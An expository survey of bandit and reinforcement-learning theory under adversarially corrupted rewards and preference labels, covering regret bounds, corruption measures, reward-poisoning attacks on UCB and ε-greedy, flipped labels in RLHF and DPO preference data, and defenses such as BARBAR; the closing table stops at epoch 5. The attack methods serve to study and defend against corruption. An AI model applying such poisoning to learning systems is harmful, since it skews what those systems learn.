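# Learning guarantees under adversarially corrupted rewards and preference labels

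## Background on learning from rewards and comparisons

Many learning systems improve from feedback on their own choices. For example, a news site records whether a visitor clicks the headline it showed, and a chatbot developer asks people which of two answers they prefer. Outsiders can tamper with this feedback. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the examples of botnets that simulate clicks on advertisements and competitors who post fake reviews. Research on learning under adversarial corruption examines how much a learner loses when an adversary alters part of its feedback. Researchers measure the corruption by either the total size of the alterations or their number. They usually compare the learner's performance with what it could achieve on honest feedback, so this section starts with the theory of honest feedback.

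### Bandits, gaps and regret

The simplest model is the K-armed bandit, named after a gambler's choice among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with different, unknown payoffs. In the version that Slivkins (2019) presents in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a learner picks one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The learner does not know the distributions and sees only the reward of the arm it picked.

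Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a, and μ⋆ for the highest of these averages. The gap of an arm, Δ(a) = μ⋆ − μ(a), is what the learner gives up on average each time it picks that arm instead of the best one. Regret adds up these losses over all T rounds:

R(T) = μ⋆·T − Σₜ μ(aₜ),

where aₜ is the arm picked in round t. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T. A learner that gets better has regret growing more slowly than T, so that its loss per round shrinks towards zero.

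An example with two arms shows why a learner must explore. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and both otherwise give 0. A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the higher observed average. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A gives 1 and B gives 0 on the first try. B's average is then 0 and A's average stays above 0, so the learner picks A forever and collects no more data about B. Over a million rounds, it loses about 100,000 units of expected reward compared with always picking B.

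An obvious fix is to try every arm N times and then commit to the one with the best average. Slivkins shows that the best choice of N gives a regret of about T^(2/3) for two arms, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the learner must choose N in advance, so it explores far more than necessary when the gap between the arms is wide and may explore too little to tell them apart when the gap is narrow.

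### Confidence intervals and active arm elimination

A better learner lets the observed rewards decide when to stop exploring, and for that it needs to know how far an observed average may lie from the true one. After n pulls of an arm, Slivkins sets the confidence radius at

r = √(2 ln T / n).

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent draws strays from its expected value, implies that an arm's true average is more than r away from its observed average with probability at most 2/T⁴. The arm's confidence interval runs from r below the observed average to r above it. Slivkins adds up the failure probabilities over all arms and all pull counts and finds that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T², every interval contains its arm's true average throughout the run.

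Active arm elimination (Slivkins calls it successive elimination) uses these intervals as follows.

1. Mark every arm as active.
2. Pull each active arm once, then recompute its average and its interval.
3. Drop every arm whose interval lies wholly below the interval of some other arm.
4. Go back to step 2 with the arms that remain, until the T rounds run out.

Suppose every interval contains its arm's true average. Then the learner never drops the best arm, because every arm it drops in step 3 is worse than another. It drops an inferior arm once that arm's interval no longer overlaps the best arm's. The two can overlap only while Δ ≤ 4r, and r shrinks with each pull. Substituting the formula for r and solving for n shows that the learner pulls the inferior arm at most about 32 ln T / Δ² times.

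In the example with averages of 0.6 and 0.5, Δ is 0.1. If T is one million, ln T is about 13.8. When the observed averages are close to the true ones, the two intervals separate once r reaches 0.05, after about 11,000 pulls of each arm. With unlucky draws, separation can take up to about 44,000 pulls of each arm. The learner therefore loses about 1,100 units of reward, or up to about 4,400 with unlucky draws. Always picking the weaker arm would lose 100,000.

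This learner does all of its exploration early and never reverses an elimination, which makes it efficient on uncorrupted data but also vulnerable to an adversary.

### The two benchmark rates on clean data

In arm elimination, each pull of an inferior arm adds Δ to the regret. The learner pulls such an arm at most about log(T)/Δ² times, up to a constant factor, so the arm contributes at most about log(T)/Δ. The total regret is the sum of these contributions over the inferior arms.

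In this formula, regret rises as the gap narrows, because the learner needs many more pulls to tell the arms apart, and that outweighs the smaller loss on each pull. For very narrow gaps the formula overstates the regret, since a learner cannot lose more than Δ per round. Slivkins accounts for this by splitting the arms at a threshold gap. Arms below the threshold together add at most the threshold times T to the regret, while each arm above it adds at most about log(T) divided by the threshold. Choosing the threshold to balance these two sums gives a regret of about √(KT log T), whatever the gaps are. Slivkins credits Audibert and Bubeck with an algorithm that reduces this to √(KT).

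The two benchmarks for clean data are log(T)/Δ per inferior arm when the gaps are reasonably wide and √(KT) in the worst case. In the running example they are 138 and 1,414. These figures omit constants (active arm elimination lost 8 to 32 times the first figure), so their growth with T matters more than their values. If T goes from one million to a hundred million, log(T)/Δ rises by a third and √(KT) rises tenfold.

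Neither benchmark can be improved much. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves that for any learner, some problem forces a regret of at least (1/20)√(KT). In the hard case, K − 1 arms give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the remaining arm does so with probability 1/2 + √(K/T). Detecting a difference of Δ between two averages takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations, which here is T/K per arm and uses up all the rounds. With two arms and a million rounds, the gap is 0.0014. The logarithmic formula then gives a regret of nearly 9,800, but a learner that picked the wrong arm every round would have a regret of only 1,414.

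The logarithmic rate also has a matching lower bound, which Slivkins attributes to Lai and Robbins. The bound applies only to learners that do reasonably well on every problem, because a learner that always picks arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is the best. Similarly, some lower bounds for corrupted data hold only for learners that are also near-optimal on clean data.

### Contexts and features

In most applications the best choice depends on the circumstances, and there are too many possible choices to try each one. The linear contextual bandit deals with both difficulties. At the start of each round the learner receives a set of available actions, each described by a feature vector, a list of d numbers. For a news site these might encode the visitor's location, the topic of the article and combinations of the two. The set can change from round to round. In the formulation of He, Zhou and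 colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, the reward of an action with features x is

r = ⟨θ⋆, x⟩ + noise,

a weighted sum of the features, where θ⋆ is a vector of d weights that the learner does not know. Regret now compares the learner's action in each round with the best action available in that round.

Because all actions share the same weights, a reward from one action carries information about the others. The standard algorithm, OFUL, estimates θ⋆ by ridge regression, which finds the weights that best predict past rewards, with a penalty on large weights. It then builds a confidence region, the counterpart of a confidence interval, around the estimate and picks the action that has the highest predicted reward under any weights in the region. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. An action can have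 a high optimistic prediction because past data support it or because there is little data on it, and both are good reasons to try it.

On clean data, OFUL's regret is at most of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability, as *Variance-Dependent Regret Lower Bounds for Contextual Bandits* (2025) restates. He and colleagues cite a lower bound of the same order. The upper bound does not depend on the number of actions, so it also covers action sets of unlimited size. Slivkins gives a smaller rate, √(dT), for the linear problem, but rates of that form apply when the number of actions per round is moderate and enters only through a logarithm.

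### Sequences of decisions

A Markov decision process (MDP) differs from a bandit in that the learner's actions can affect the situations it meets next. At each step, the learner is in a state, such as a patient's present condition, and takes an action, such as a dose. It receives a reward, and the environment draws the next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. In an episodic MDP, each episode lasts H steps, and the horizon T here counts episodes. A policy gives an action for every state at every step, and its value is its expected total reward over one episode. Regret is the sum, over the T episodes, of the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the learner used.

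A K-armed bandit is an MDP with one state and H = 1. Longer episodes are harder because an action's value depends on the states it leads to. The learner has to estimate values backwards from the last step, so an error in the rewards at the end of an episode affects the decisions at its beginning. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, good algorithms still have regret that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of states, the number of actions and H.

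### Learning from a fixed dataset

Everything so far describes online learning, in which the learner acts, sees the result and uses it to choose its next action. In offline learning, the learner must produce a good policy using only data that has already been collected. There are no rounds over which to compute regret, so the usual measure is suboptimality, the difference in value between the best policy and the learner's policy.

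An offline learner cannot collect more data on actions that its log rarely or never includes. Slivkins describes a simple way to estimate what a new policy would have earned from a log of contexts, actions and rewards, provided that the log also records the probability with which the old system chose each action. The learner keeps the entries where the new policy would have chosen the same action, and divides each reward by the recorded probability to make up for the entries it discards. With N entries, the error is about √(1/(p₀N)), where p₀ is the smallest probability with which the old system chose any action. For a million entries, the error is about 0.0014 if p₀ = 0.5 and 0.01 if the old system tried some actions only one time in a hundred. If it never tried them, the method fails. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the states and actions that a good policy would visit, and offline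 guarantees nearly always include an assumption about it.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give either of them a score. In the dueling bandit the learner therefore picks two options and receives a preference label, a single bit that records which of the two the labeler preferred. The theory needs some connection between these labels and rewards. The usual one, in the notation of Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, is

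P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the link function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. The most common choice is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Only differences matter here, so no number of comparisons can reveal whether both options are good or both are bad.

The sigmoid curve flattens at its ends. When the reward difference rises from 4 to 5, the preference probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.993, so the learner needs a great many labels to tell the two differences apart. The constant κ measures this flattening as the smallest slope of the link function over the allowed range of reward differences. For the sigmoid, κ is about 0.018 if differences can be as large as 4, and it shrinks exponentially as the range widens. Many regret bounds include a factor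 of 1/κ.

To recover rewards from labels, the learner usually fits them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards under which the observed labels would have been most probable. Suppose that labelers compare A with B 100 times and prefer A in 73 cases. The most likely difference in reward solves σ(z) = 0.73, which gives z = ln(73/27), or about 0.99. With feature vectors the same principle yields one equation for all comparisons together. Let φᵢ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two options in comparison i, and let oᵢ be 1 if the labeler preferred the first option and 0 otherwise. The fitted weights θ satisfy

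Σᵢ (oᵢ − σ(⟨φᵢ, θ⟩)) φᵢ = 0.

Each bracket is the actual label minus the predicted probability, so at the fitted weights the prediction errors cancel out in every feature direction. Every label enters the sum in the same way, whoever supplied it. Di and colleagues add a small penalty on large weights because, without one, a labeler who preferred A all 100 times would make the estimated difference infinite.

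*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) applies the earlier methods to this setting by treating the difference between two feature vectors as a single action. Regret counts both options in each comparison, because when a learner keeps comparing the best option with a poor one, half of the options it presents are still poor. With uncorrupted labels, one of the paper's algorithms has regret of about d√T/κ, which is the linear contextual bandit rate multiplied by 1/κ.

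Developers train language models on comparisons of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and the developer fits a reward model to their labels, then trains the language model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the separate reward model. It expresses the reward through the language model's own output probabilities and fits the language model directly to the labels by maximum likelihood.

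## How corruption is measured and what the adversary can see

A guarantee for corrupted feedback limits the learner's loss in terms of how much the adversary altered. Two guarantees that look alike may measure this amount differently, with one counting altered rounds and the other adding up the sizes of the alterations. They may also differ in whether the adversary knows which option the learner has just taken.

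### Total magnitude and number of corrupted rounds

In the model that Lykouris and colleagues introduced for bandits, the environment draws an honest reward rₜ(a) for every arm a in every round t, and the adversary may replace it with another number, r̃ₜ(a). The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and total magnitude adds this up over the rounds:

C = Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)|.

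If the adversary raises arm A's reward by 0.3 and lowers arm B's by 0.5, the round adds the larger change, 0.5, to C, whichever arm the learner pulls. Lykouris and colleagues also show that a finer count is enough, because each arm's contribution to their regret bound depends only on the changes to that arm and to the best one.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use the same sum, but they first describe C as the number of rounds that the adversary corrupts. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no change exceeds 1, so the sum is at most the number of corrupted rounds. For binary labels the two are equal because a flip changes the label by exactly 1, as Di and colleagues point out for preference labels.

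With numerical ratings, the total magnitude of corruption and the number of corrupted rounds can differ greatly. Suppose that users rate 100,000 recommendations, one per round, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the adversary can change the ratings by a total of 1,000. It could corrupt all 100,000 rounds by 0.01 each, or only 1,000 rounds by a full point each. The small changes can narrow a gap of 0.1 between two arms to 0.08 at worst, however long they continue. The large changes, if concentrated in the opening rounds, can make the best arm look worthless while a learner such as active arm elimination is deciding which arms to drop.

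Some researchers use measures that give concentrated changes more weight. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) compares five measures from earlier work. One is √(T·Σₜcₜ²), where cₜ is the change in round t, and another is T times the largest single change. For the adversary that moves every rating by 0.01, both equal 1,000, the same as total magnitude. For the adversary that changes 1,000 ratings by a full point, they equal 10,000 and 100,000. A bound that is linear in either measure is therefore a weaker guarantee than one that is linear in total magnitude, but only when the corruption is uneven.

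When corruption is measured by total magnitude, an adversary that reports a reward of one million just once makes C about a million, and a bound that grows with C becomes useless. A learner that knows the range of honest rewards can avoid this by clipping observations to that range. In the setting of *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026), honest observations lie between −2 and 2, so clipping limits the effective corruption to at most 4 in any round.

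### A corrupted fraction of a dataset

In offline learning, where the dataset is fixed, researchers usually measure corruption as a fraction ε of the records. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) let an adversary change an ε-fraction of a preference dataset arbitrarily. The adversary can flip labels and also rewrite the two outputs that the labeler supposedly compared.

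Corruption models differ in whether the adversary sees the data before it acts. Under Huber contamination, each record comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution of the adversary's choosing with probability ε. The adversary fixes its distribution in advance and can neither see the honest records nor remove any. Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects the whole honest dataset, then chooses up to an ε-fraction of the records and replaces them with whatever it likes.

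Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them about medical questions, and ε is 1%. Under strong contamination, the adversary can find those 1,000 comparisons and reverse them all, leaving no honest evidence on medical questions. Under Huber contamination, the best it can do is make all its own records reversed medical comparisons. The dataset then has about 1,000 of these and about 990 honest ones, so the learner sees a near-tie on medical questions, which at least looks suspicious.

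The names of corruption models can be misleading. Mandal and colleagues call their model Huber corruption, but their adversary can change any ε-fraction of the data arbitrarily, which is closer to strong contamination. Gupta and colleagues analyze a model closer to Huber's original in the online setting, where each round is corrupted with a fixed probability η and the adversary chooses only what the change will be. They observe that this amounts to shifting each arm's average reward by at most η. Such an adversary cannot concentrate on the early rounds, and its interference causes a loss of about ηT.

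### Corrupted labelers and corrupted states

When labels come from several people, the adversary may control some of them. Corruption is then measured as the share of labelers the adversary controls, and it may set all of their labels, as the section on hostile labelers describes.

Suppose that 200 labelers supply 500 comparisons each, 100,000 in all, and that the adversary corrupts 1% of the comparisons. Then ε = 0.01 and C = εT = 1,000 flips. Two labelers, 1% of the total, produce exactly this many if they reverse every judgment. The adversary could also flip five labels from each of the 200 labelers, making every labeler's record partly false. A learner that can withstand any 1,000 flips can therefore withstand two hostile labelers, but one that relies on identifying hostile labelers and ignoring their labels may have no defense against 1,000 scattered flips, since no labeler stands out.

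The table compares these cases with one in which the adversary shifts every rating by 0.01. In that case, the 200 people give numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

| Case | Total magnitude | Corrupted rounds | Corrupted fraction | Labelers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelers reverse all their labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 2 (1%) |
| Adversary flips five labels of each labeler | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 200 (100%) |
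| Adversary moves every rating by 0.01 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 200 (100%) |

Equating 1% of labels with 1% of labelers also assumes equal workloads, but on many labeling projects a few people do much of the work. If one of the 200 labelers had supplied 10,000 of the comparisons, the adversary could control 10% of the labels by controlling that one person, 0.5% of the labelers. The number of labels a hostile labeler supplies is only an upper limit on the number of flips. A hostile labeler who answers by tossing a coin still gives the honest answer about half the time, so 500 such answers contain around 250 flips.

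In a corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP), the observed reward in each state is a fixed function of the true reward there, and in some states the two differ. The total corruption C therefore has no fixed budget and grows each time the learner visits a corrupted state. For example, a cleaning robot with a blocked dirt sensor in one room would record that room as clean on every visit. If the error is 0.8 per visit, 1,000 visits add 800 to C and 10,000 visits add 8,000. More visits do not help the learner find the error, because each one returns the same wrong reward.

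### The order of moves

In online learning, the adversary's power depends on what it knows when it acts. A round against the weak adversary of Lykouris and colleagues goes as follows.

1. The learner sets the probability with which it will pull each arm.
2. The environment draws an honest reward for every arm.
3. The adversary, which knows these probabilities, all the honest rewards and the whole history, sets the observed reward of every arm.
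4. The learner draws an arm and receives that arm's observed reward.

Against the strong adversary of He and colleagues and of Di and Gu, the learner moves earlier.

1. The learner draws an action.
2. The environment generates an honest reward for that action.
3. The adversary sees both the action and the reward, and chooses an amount to add.
4. The learner receives the sum.

Both adversaries can react to everything the learner did in earlier rounds. The weak adversary differs only in that it can't see the learner's random draw in the current round.

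The strong adversary sees the learner's action before corrupting the reward, so it can wait for the rounds that matter to it. Di and Gu describe an adversary that does nothing until the learner draws a rarely sampled action, and only then uses its budget. Suppose a learner pulls arm B with probability 1/100 in each of 10,000 rounds, and the adversary wants to change B's reward by 1 whenever the learner pulls it. The strong adversary acts in about 100 rounds and uses about 100 units of corruption. The weak adversary does not know which rounds these will be, so it has to alter B's reward in all 10,000 and uses 10,000 units. With a budget of 100, it would corrupt one pull of B on average. Many algorithms give a reward from a rarely sampled action extra weight, often the inverse of its sampling probability, to make up for how seldom it occurs. Against a strong adversary, each unit of corruption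 on arm B could then be multiplied by 100.

The weak adversary has a minor advantage over the strong one because it sees the honest rewards of arms the learner does not pull. It can therefore follow a rule such as "lower A's reward whenever B's draw was higher". The strong adversary sees only the reward of the arm pulled, so it cannot follow this rule exactly. But if it knows the arms' reward distributions, it can sample a substitute for B's reward and apply the rule to that, and the learner could not tell the difference.

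Liu and colleagues show that the distinction between strong and weak adversaries is equivalent to a distinction between two ways of counting corruption. A strong adversary could plan a change for each possible action before the learner moves ("if the learner takes A, add 0; if it takes B, subtract 1"), then apply the one for the action taken. Both adversaries can therefore be described as making such plans, with a strong adversary's corruption measured by the changes it applies, Σₜ |cₜ(aₜ)|, and a weak adversary's by the largest change planned in each round, Σₜ maxₐ |cₜ(a)|. He and colleagues note that the first sum is never larger than the second. A guarantee that regret grows by at most a given amount per unit of corruption C is therefore stronger when C counts only the changes for the actions taken.

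The distinction disappears for a learner that makes no random choices. Active arm elimination pulls its remaining arms in a fixed order, so a weak adversary can work out the next pull and act as if it had seen it. Liu and colleagues prove for linear bandits that no deterministic learner can do better against a weak adversary than against one that sees each action before corrupting the reward. The order of moves also affects what a learner can achieve when it does not know C. For example, COBE converts an algorithm that needs to know C into one that does not, but *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits and Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that this works only against a weak adversary.

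### Noise, disagreement and wrong models

Random noise can also mislead a learner, but it averages out over many rewards, whereas an adversary can push every alteration in the same direction. In the earlier example, labelers prefer A in 73 of 100 comparisons, which gives an estimated reward difference of 0.99. If random mistakes reverse each label with probability 0.1, about 68 labels favor A and the estimate drops to 0.77. An adversary who can flip ten labels would flip only those that favor A, which leaves 63 and an estimate of 0.53. With 24 flips, the adversary could make B look better. Random mistakes cannot reverse the order on average unless they affect more than half of the labels, and a learner that knows their rate can correct for them.

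Honest disagreement is harder to separate from corruption. Suppose that 20 of the 200 labelers sincerely prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones. When two answers differ mainly in length, the records look the same as if 20 hostile labelers had reversed their judgments. Someone has to decide whose preferences define the true reward, because that can't be determined from the labels. Mandal and colleagues list subjective opinions, inaccurate feedback and deliberate manipulation as reasons to distrust preference data, then model a single corrupted fraction. If the true reward is that of the majority, a guarantee based on this fraction in effect treats the honest minority's labels as errors.

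In a misspecified model, the feedback is uncorrupted but the learner's assumptions are wrong. In a linear bandit, for example, even the best weighted sum of the features may miss an action's true average reward by up to 0.01. He and colleagues and Liu and colleagues treat this error as corruption spread over all rounds. Over 100,000 rounds, C is then at most 1,000, and an algorithm built for corruption can be run with that value. With d features, the algorithm of He and colleagues adds regret of order d·C, while they report that algorithms designed for misspecification add only √d·C, which is ten times smaller with 100 features. The two problems also differ in what counts as the true reward. If the linear model predicts 0.50 for an action whose true average is 0.51, the learner earns 0.51 on average. If an adversary had added the extra 0.01, the learner would earn only 0.50.

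*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) gives an extreme example of a small change in every round. The available actions change over time according to a Markov chain, but the paper uses a learner designed for a fixed set of actions. This biases every reward by at most 2·C_mix·T^(−c), where C_mix is a constant of the chain and c is a constant above 1. With C_mix = 1, c = 1.5 and T = 100,000 rounds, the bias is at most 0.00000006 per round and 0.006 over the whole run. Total magnitude is a more sensible measure here than the number of corrupted rounds, which would count all of this feedback as corrupt. The paper accounts for the bias by making the learner's elimination threshold slightly more lenient.

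### Regret on true and on observed rewards

When observed rewards differ from true ones, a definition of regret must specify which to sum. Lykouris and colleagues mainly use the observed rewards, while Gupta and colleagues use the arms' true averages. The right choice depends on whether the corruption changes what the learner actually gets. Fake clicks on an advertisement are worth nothing to the advertiser, so true rewards are the natural choice there. Lykouris and colleagues also mention a restaurant that construction next door makes temporarily less pleasant. Diners there have a worse evening, so a recommendation system should use the observed rewards.

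Regret on observed rewards and regret on true rewards differ by at most 2C, where C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward. In any round, the observed and true rewards of the arm the learner pulls differ by at most the largest change in that round. Over all rounds, the learner's total observed reward is therefore within C of its total true reward. The same holds for a player who always pulls the best arm. Regret is the difference between the two players' totals, so it changes by at most 2C.

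A regret bound that already contains a term of order C therefore holds for both scores, up to a constant factor. For other bounds, the choice of score matters. Gupta and colleagues consider two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 1, and an adversary that swaps the two rewards in each round with probability 1/2. Over 100,000 rounds, C is about 50,000. Each arm now appears to give a reward of 1 half of the time, so the learner cannot tell which is better. Averaged over the two possibilities for which arm is better, any learner loses 50,000 in true reward. On observed rewards the arms are equally good, and an algorithm for fully adversarial rewards such as Exp3 has regret of order √T, which is about 316. According to Gupta and colleagues, the observed regret of such algorithms looks small because they lose steadily on the uncorrupted rounds and make up for it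 on the corrupted ones. They also define a regret that counts only the uncorrupted rounds, and it too includes a loss of order C.

The 2C argument requires counting corruption as for a weak adversary, including corruption of arms the learner did not pull. For a strong adversary, only corruption of the pulled arm counts, so the observed rewards of the other arms could be anything, and a comparison with the best arm's observed total would not mean much. Di and Gu, like He and colleagues, therefore measure regret on true rewards. With preference labels there is hardly a choice, because the learner never receives rewards to add up. Di and colleagues compute regret from true rewards, and Mandal and colleagues do the same for suboptimality.

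## Bandits with a bounded amount of corruption

Active arm elimination never reinstates an eliminated arm, so if an adversary causes it to eliminate the best arm early on, it never plays that arm again. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting on the order of log T early rounds is enough to do this.

In the running example, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, arm B does so with probability 0.6, and T is one million. Suppose the adversary makes every reward from A look like 1 and every reward from B look like 0. The observed averages are then 1 apart, so the two confidence intervals separate once the radius r falls below 0.5, which takes 8 ln T, or 111, pulls of each arm. The learner then drops B, the better arm. About half of A's rewards would be 1 anyway and about 40% of B's would be 0, so the adversary has to change only about 122 rewards. It can then stop, because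 the learner pulls A for the rest of the run and loses about 100,000 units of reward, compared with 1,100 to 4,400 on clean data. If T rises to 100 million, the adversary needs about 160 changes and the learner loses 10 million.

### What attacks on standard algorithms cost

An attacker may want the learner to favor a particular option, such as a competitor's product or a certain medical treatment. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each pull and its reward, and can subtract any amount from the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker succeeds if the learner pulls a chosen inferior arm, the target, in nearly every round.

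Their attacker leaves the target's rewards alone and lowers those of the other arms. It has to alter a reward only when the learner pulls one of those other arms, which happens less and less often as the learner comes to favor the target. Raising the target's rewards would also work, but the learner would then pull the target nearly all the time, and the attacker would have to alter the reward in each of those rounds.

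Suppose the attacker wants the learner to pull A and knows the true averages. It can turn a third of B's 1s into 0s, which lowers B's average from 0.6 to 0.4. A now looks better by 0.1, and a learner that achieves the clean rate pulls B only about log(T)/Δ² times, or 1,400. The attacker changes about 280 rewards, and the learner loses nearly 100,000 in reward. Jun and colleagues prove that this kind of attack succeeds against any learner whose regret on clean data is logarithmic in T. Such a learner does well on clean data because it rarely pulls the arm that looks worse, but this also means the attacker has few rewards to change.

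A real attacker would rarely know the true averages, but Jun and colleagues show that two popular algorithms can be attacked without them. One is ε-greedy, which pulls the arm with the highest observed average except in occasional rounds of random exploration. The other is UCB, which pulls the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. After each pull of a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts just enough reward to keep that arm's observed average below the target's, by a margin that allows for statistical error. The total amount subtracted again grows as log T. Against UCB, an attacker who knows T in advance can reduce this growth to √(log T).

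In a simulation of 10,000 rounds with two arms, ε-greedy pulled the weaker arm 6 times without the attack and 9,994 times with it. In another simulation, of ten million rounds, UCB pulled the weaker arm 156 times without the attack and in all but two rounds with it. Rewards in these simulations have no lower limit, which helps the attacker because a single subtraction can be very large. Jun and colleagues say that bounded rewards need a separate analysis. In the arm elimination example above, rewards are bounded and the attack also needs little corruption.

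*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives the first lower bound on the corruption needed to attack UCB, and an attack that matches it up to log log T factors. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, consider a system that updates in batches, so the attacker can alter stored rewards before the learner reads them. For ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling, the attacker seeks the smallest change that makes the learner pull the target arm with high probability after the update. They measure the change by the square root of the sum of the squared alterations, so many small alterations count for less than a few large ones with the same total.

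Because UCB makes no random choices, a weak adversary can carry out the same attack with the same amount of corruption. If the learner randomized, a weak adversary would have to lower B's average in every round. In the example, this takes 0.2 of corruption per round, or 200,000 over the run instead of 280. Most of the defenses below rely on this difference.

### Wider confidence intervals

The simplest defense does not need randomness. If the adversary can alter rewards by at most C in total, it can move the average of n pulls by at most C/n. Lykouris and colleagues therefore add C/n to the confidence radius:

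r = √(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n,

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With this radius, every interval still contains the arm's true average with high probability, so the learner never drops the best arm.

This slows learning, because the learner can drop an arm with gap Δ only once both parts of the radius are small compared with Δ. That takes about log(T)/Δ² pulls for the first part and about C/Δ pulls for the second. Each pull of the arm adds Δ to the regret, so the extra C/Δ pulls add about C for each inferior arm, whatever its gap.

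This defense needs an upper limit on C in advance, and allowing for that much corruption increases the learner's loss even if nobody corrupts anything. Suppose the learner in the running example allows for C = 1,000 but all the rewards are uncorrupted. When the observed averages are close to the true ones, the intervals separate after about 41,000 pulls of each arm instead of 11,000, and the learner loses about 4,100 instead of 1,100.

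### Slower copies of the learner

Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of arm elimination to avoid extra regret when the rewards are not corrupted. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. Each copy keeps its own averages and its own list of active arms. The fast copy uses ordinary confidence intervals. The slow copy needs only slightly wider ones, because the adversary must set the rewards before the random draw decides which copy will use them. On average, only 1/C of the corruption reaches the slow copy, so the expected total there is at most 1. Lykouris and colleagues prove that the actual total is at most ln(1/δ) + 3 with probability 1 − δ.

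When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner pulls an arm that is still active in the slow copy. On clean data, running both copies incurs about twice the regret of running one.

The slow copy runs in only one round out of C, and under attack the learner may pull the wrong arm until the slow copy has collected enough data to correct it. In the running example, the adversary needed 122 units of corruption to fool arm elimination. The slow copy needs more than 11,000 pulls of each arm. If the learner allows for C = 122, collecting them would take more than 2.6 million rounds, which is longer than the whole run.

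The defense also fails against a strong adversary, which sees each pull before it acts. Once the fast copy has dropped B, every pull of B comes from the slow copy, so the adversary can save its budget for those rounds.

The two-copy method still requires the learner to know C. When C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues use about log T copies, or layers, and sample layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). With a million rounds there are about 20 layers. If C is 100, layer 7, which runs in about one round out of 128, is the first to receive less than one unit of corruption on average. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. Lykouris and colleagues call this a race because the fast layers give a rough answer early and the slower ones confirm or correct it.

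With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

Σ (K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T)/Δ(a) · log(KT/δ),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The learner no longer has to know C, but C multiplies 1/Δ(a), as log T does in the clean rate. The bound grows quickly even when C is small. With ten arms and gaps of 0.1, each unit of corruption adds 900 to the bound before any logarithms.

### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues replaced this multiplication with an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), divides the run into epochs and keeps an estimated gap for each arm, initially 1. Epoch m works as follows.

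1. For each arm i, set the planned number of pulls to nᵢ = λ/(estimated gap of i)², where λ is a constant that depends on K, T and δ.
2. Make the epoch N = Σ nᵢ rounds long. In each round, pull arm i with probability nᵢ/N.
3. At the end of the epoch, divide each arm's total reward by nᵢ to get its average for this epoch alone.
4. From each average, subtract 1/16 of the arm's estimated gap, and take the highest result as the benchmark.
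5. Set each arm's new estimated gap to the benchmark minus the arm's average, or to 2^(−m) if that is larger.

The subtraction in step 4 allows for noise. The constant λ is large enough that, on uncorrupted data, an arm's average reward differs from its true mean by at most 1/16 of its estimated gap with high probability.

No estimated gap exceeds 1, so every arm gets at least about λ pulls in every epoch, however bad its past rewards. BARBAR therefore keeps collecting evidence that could correct an earlier misjudgment. It also uses only the latest epoch's rewards, so false rewards affect the next epoch directly, through the estimated gaps, and have only a fading effect after that. If it averaged over the whole run, false rewards would distort its estimates until honest data outweighed them.

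The table follows the running example in units of λ pulls, assuming that each arm's observed average equals its true average. In the last two columns, the adversary makes every reward from B look like 0 in epoch 5 and does nothing in other epochs.

| Epoch | A, honest data | B, honest data | A, epoch 5 corrupted | B, epoch 5 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
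| 3 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 118 | 256 | 118 | 256 |
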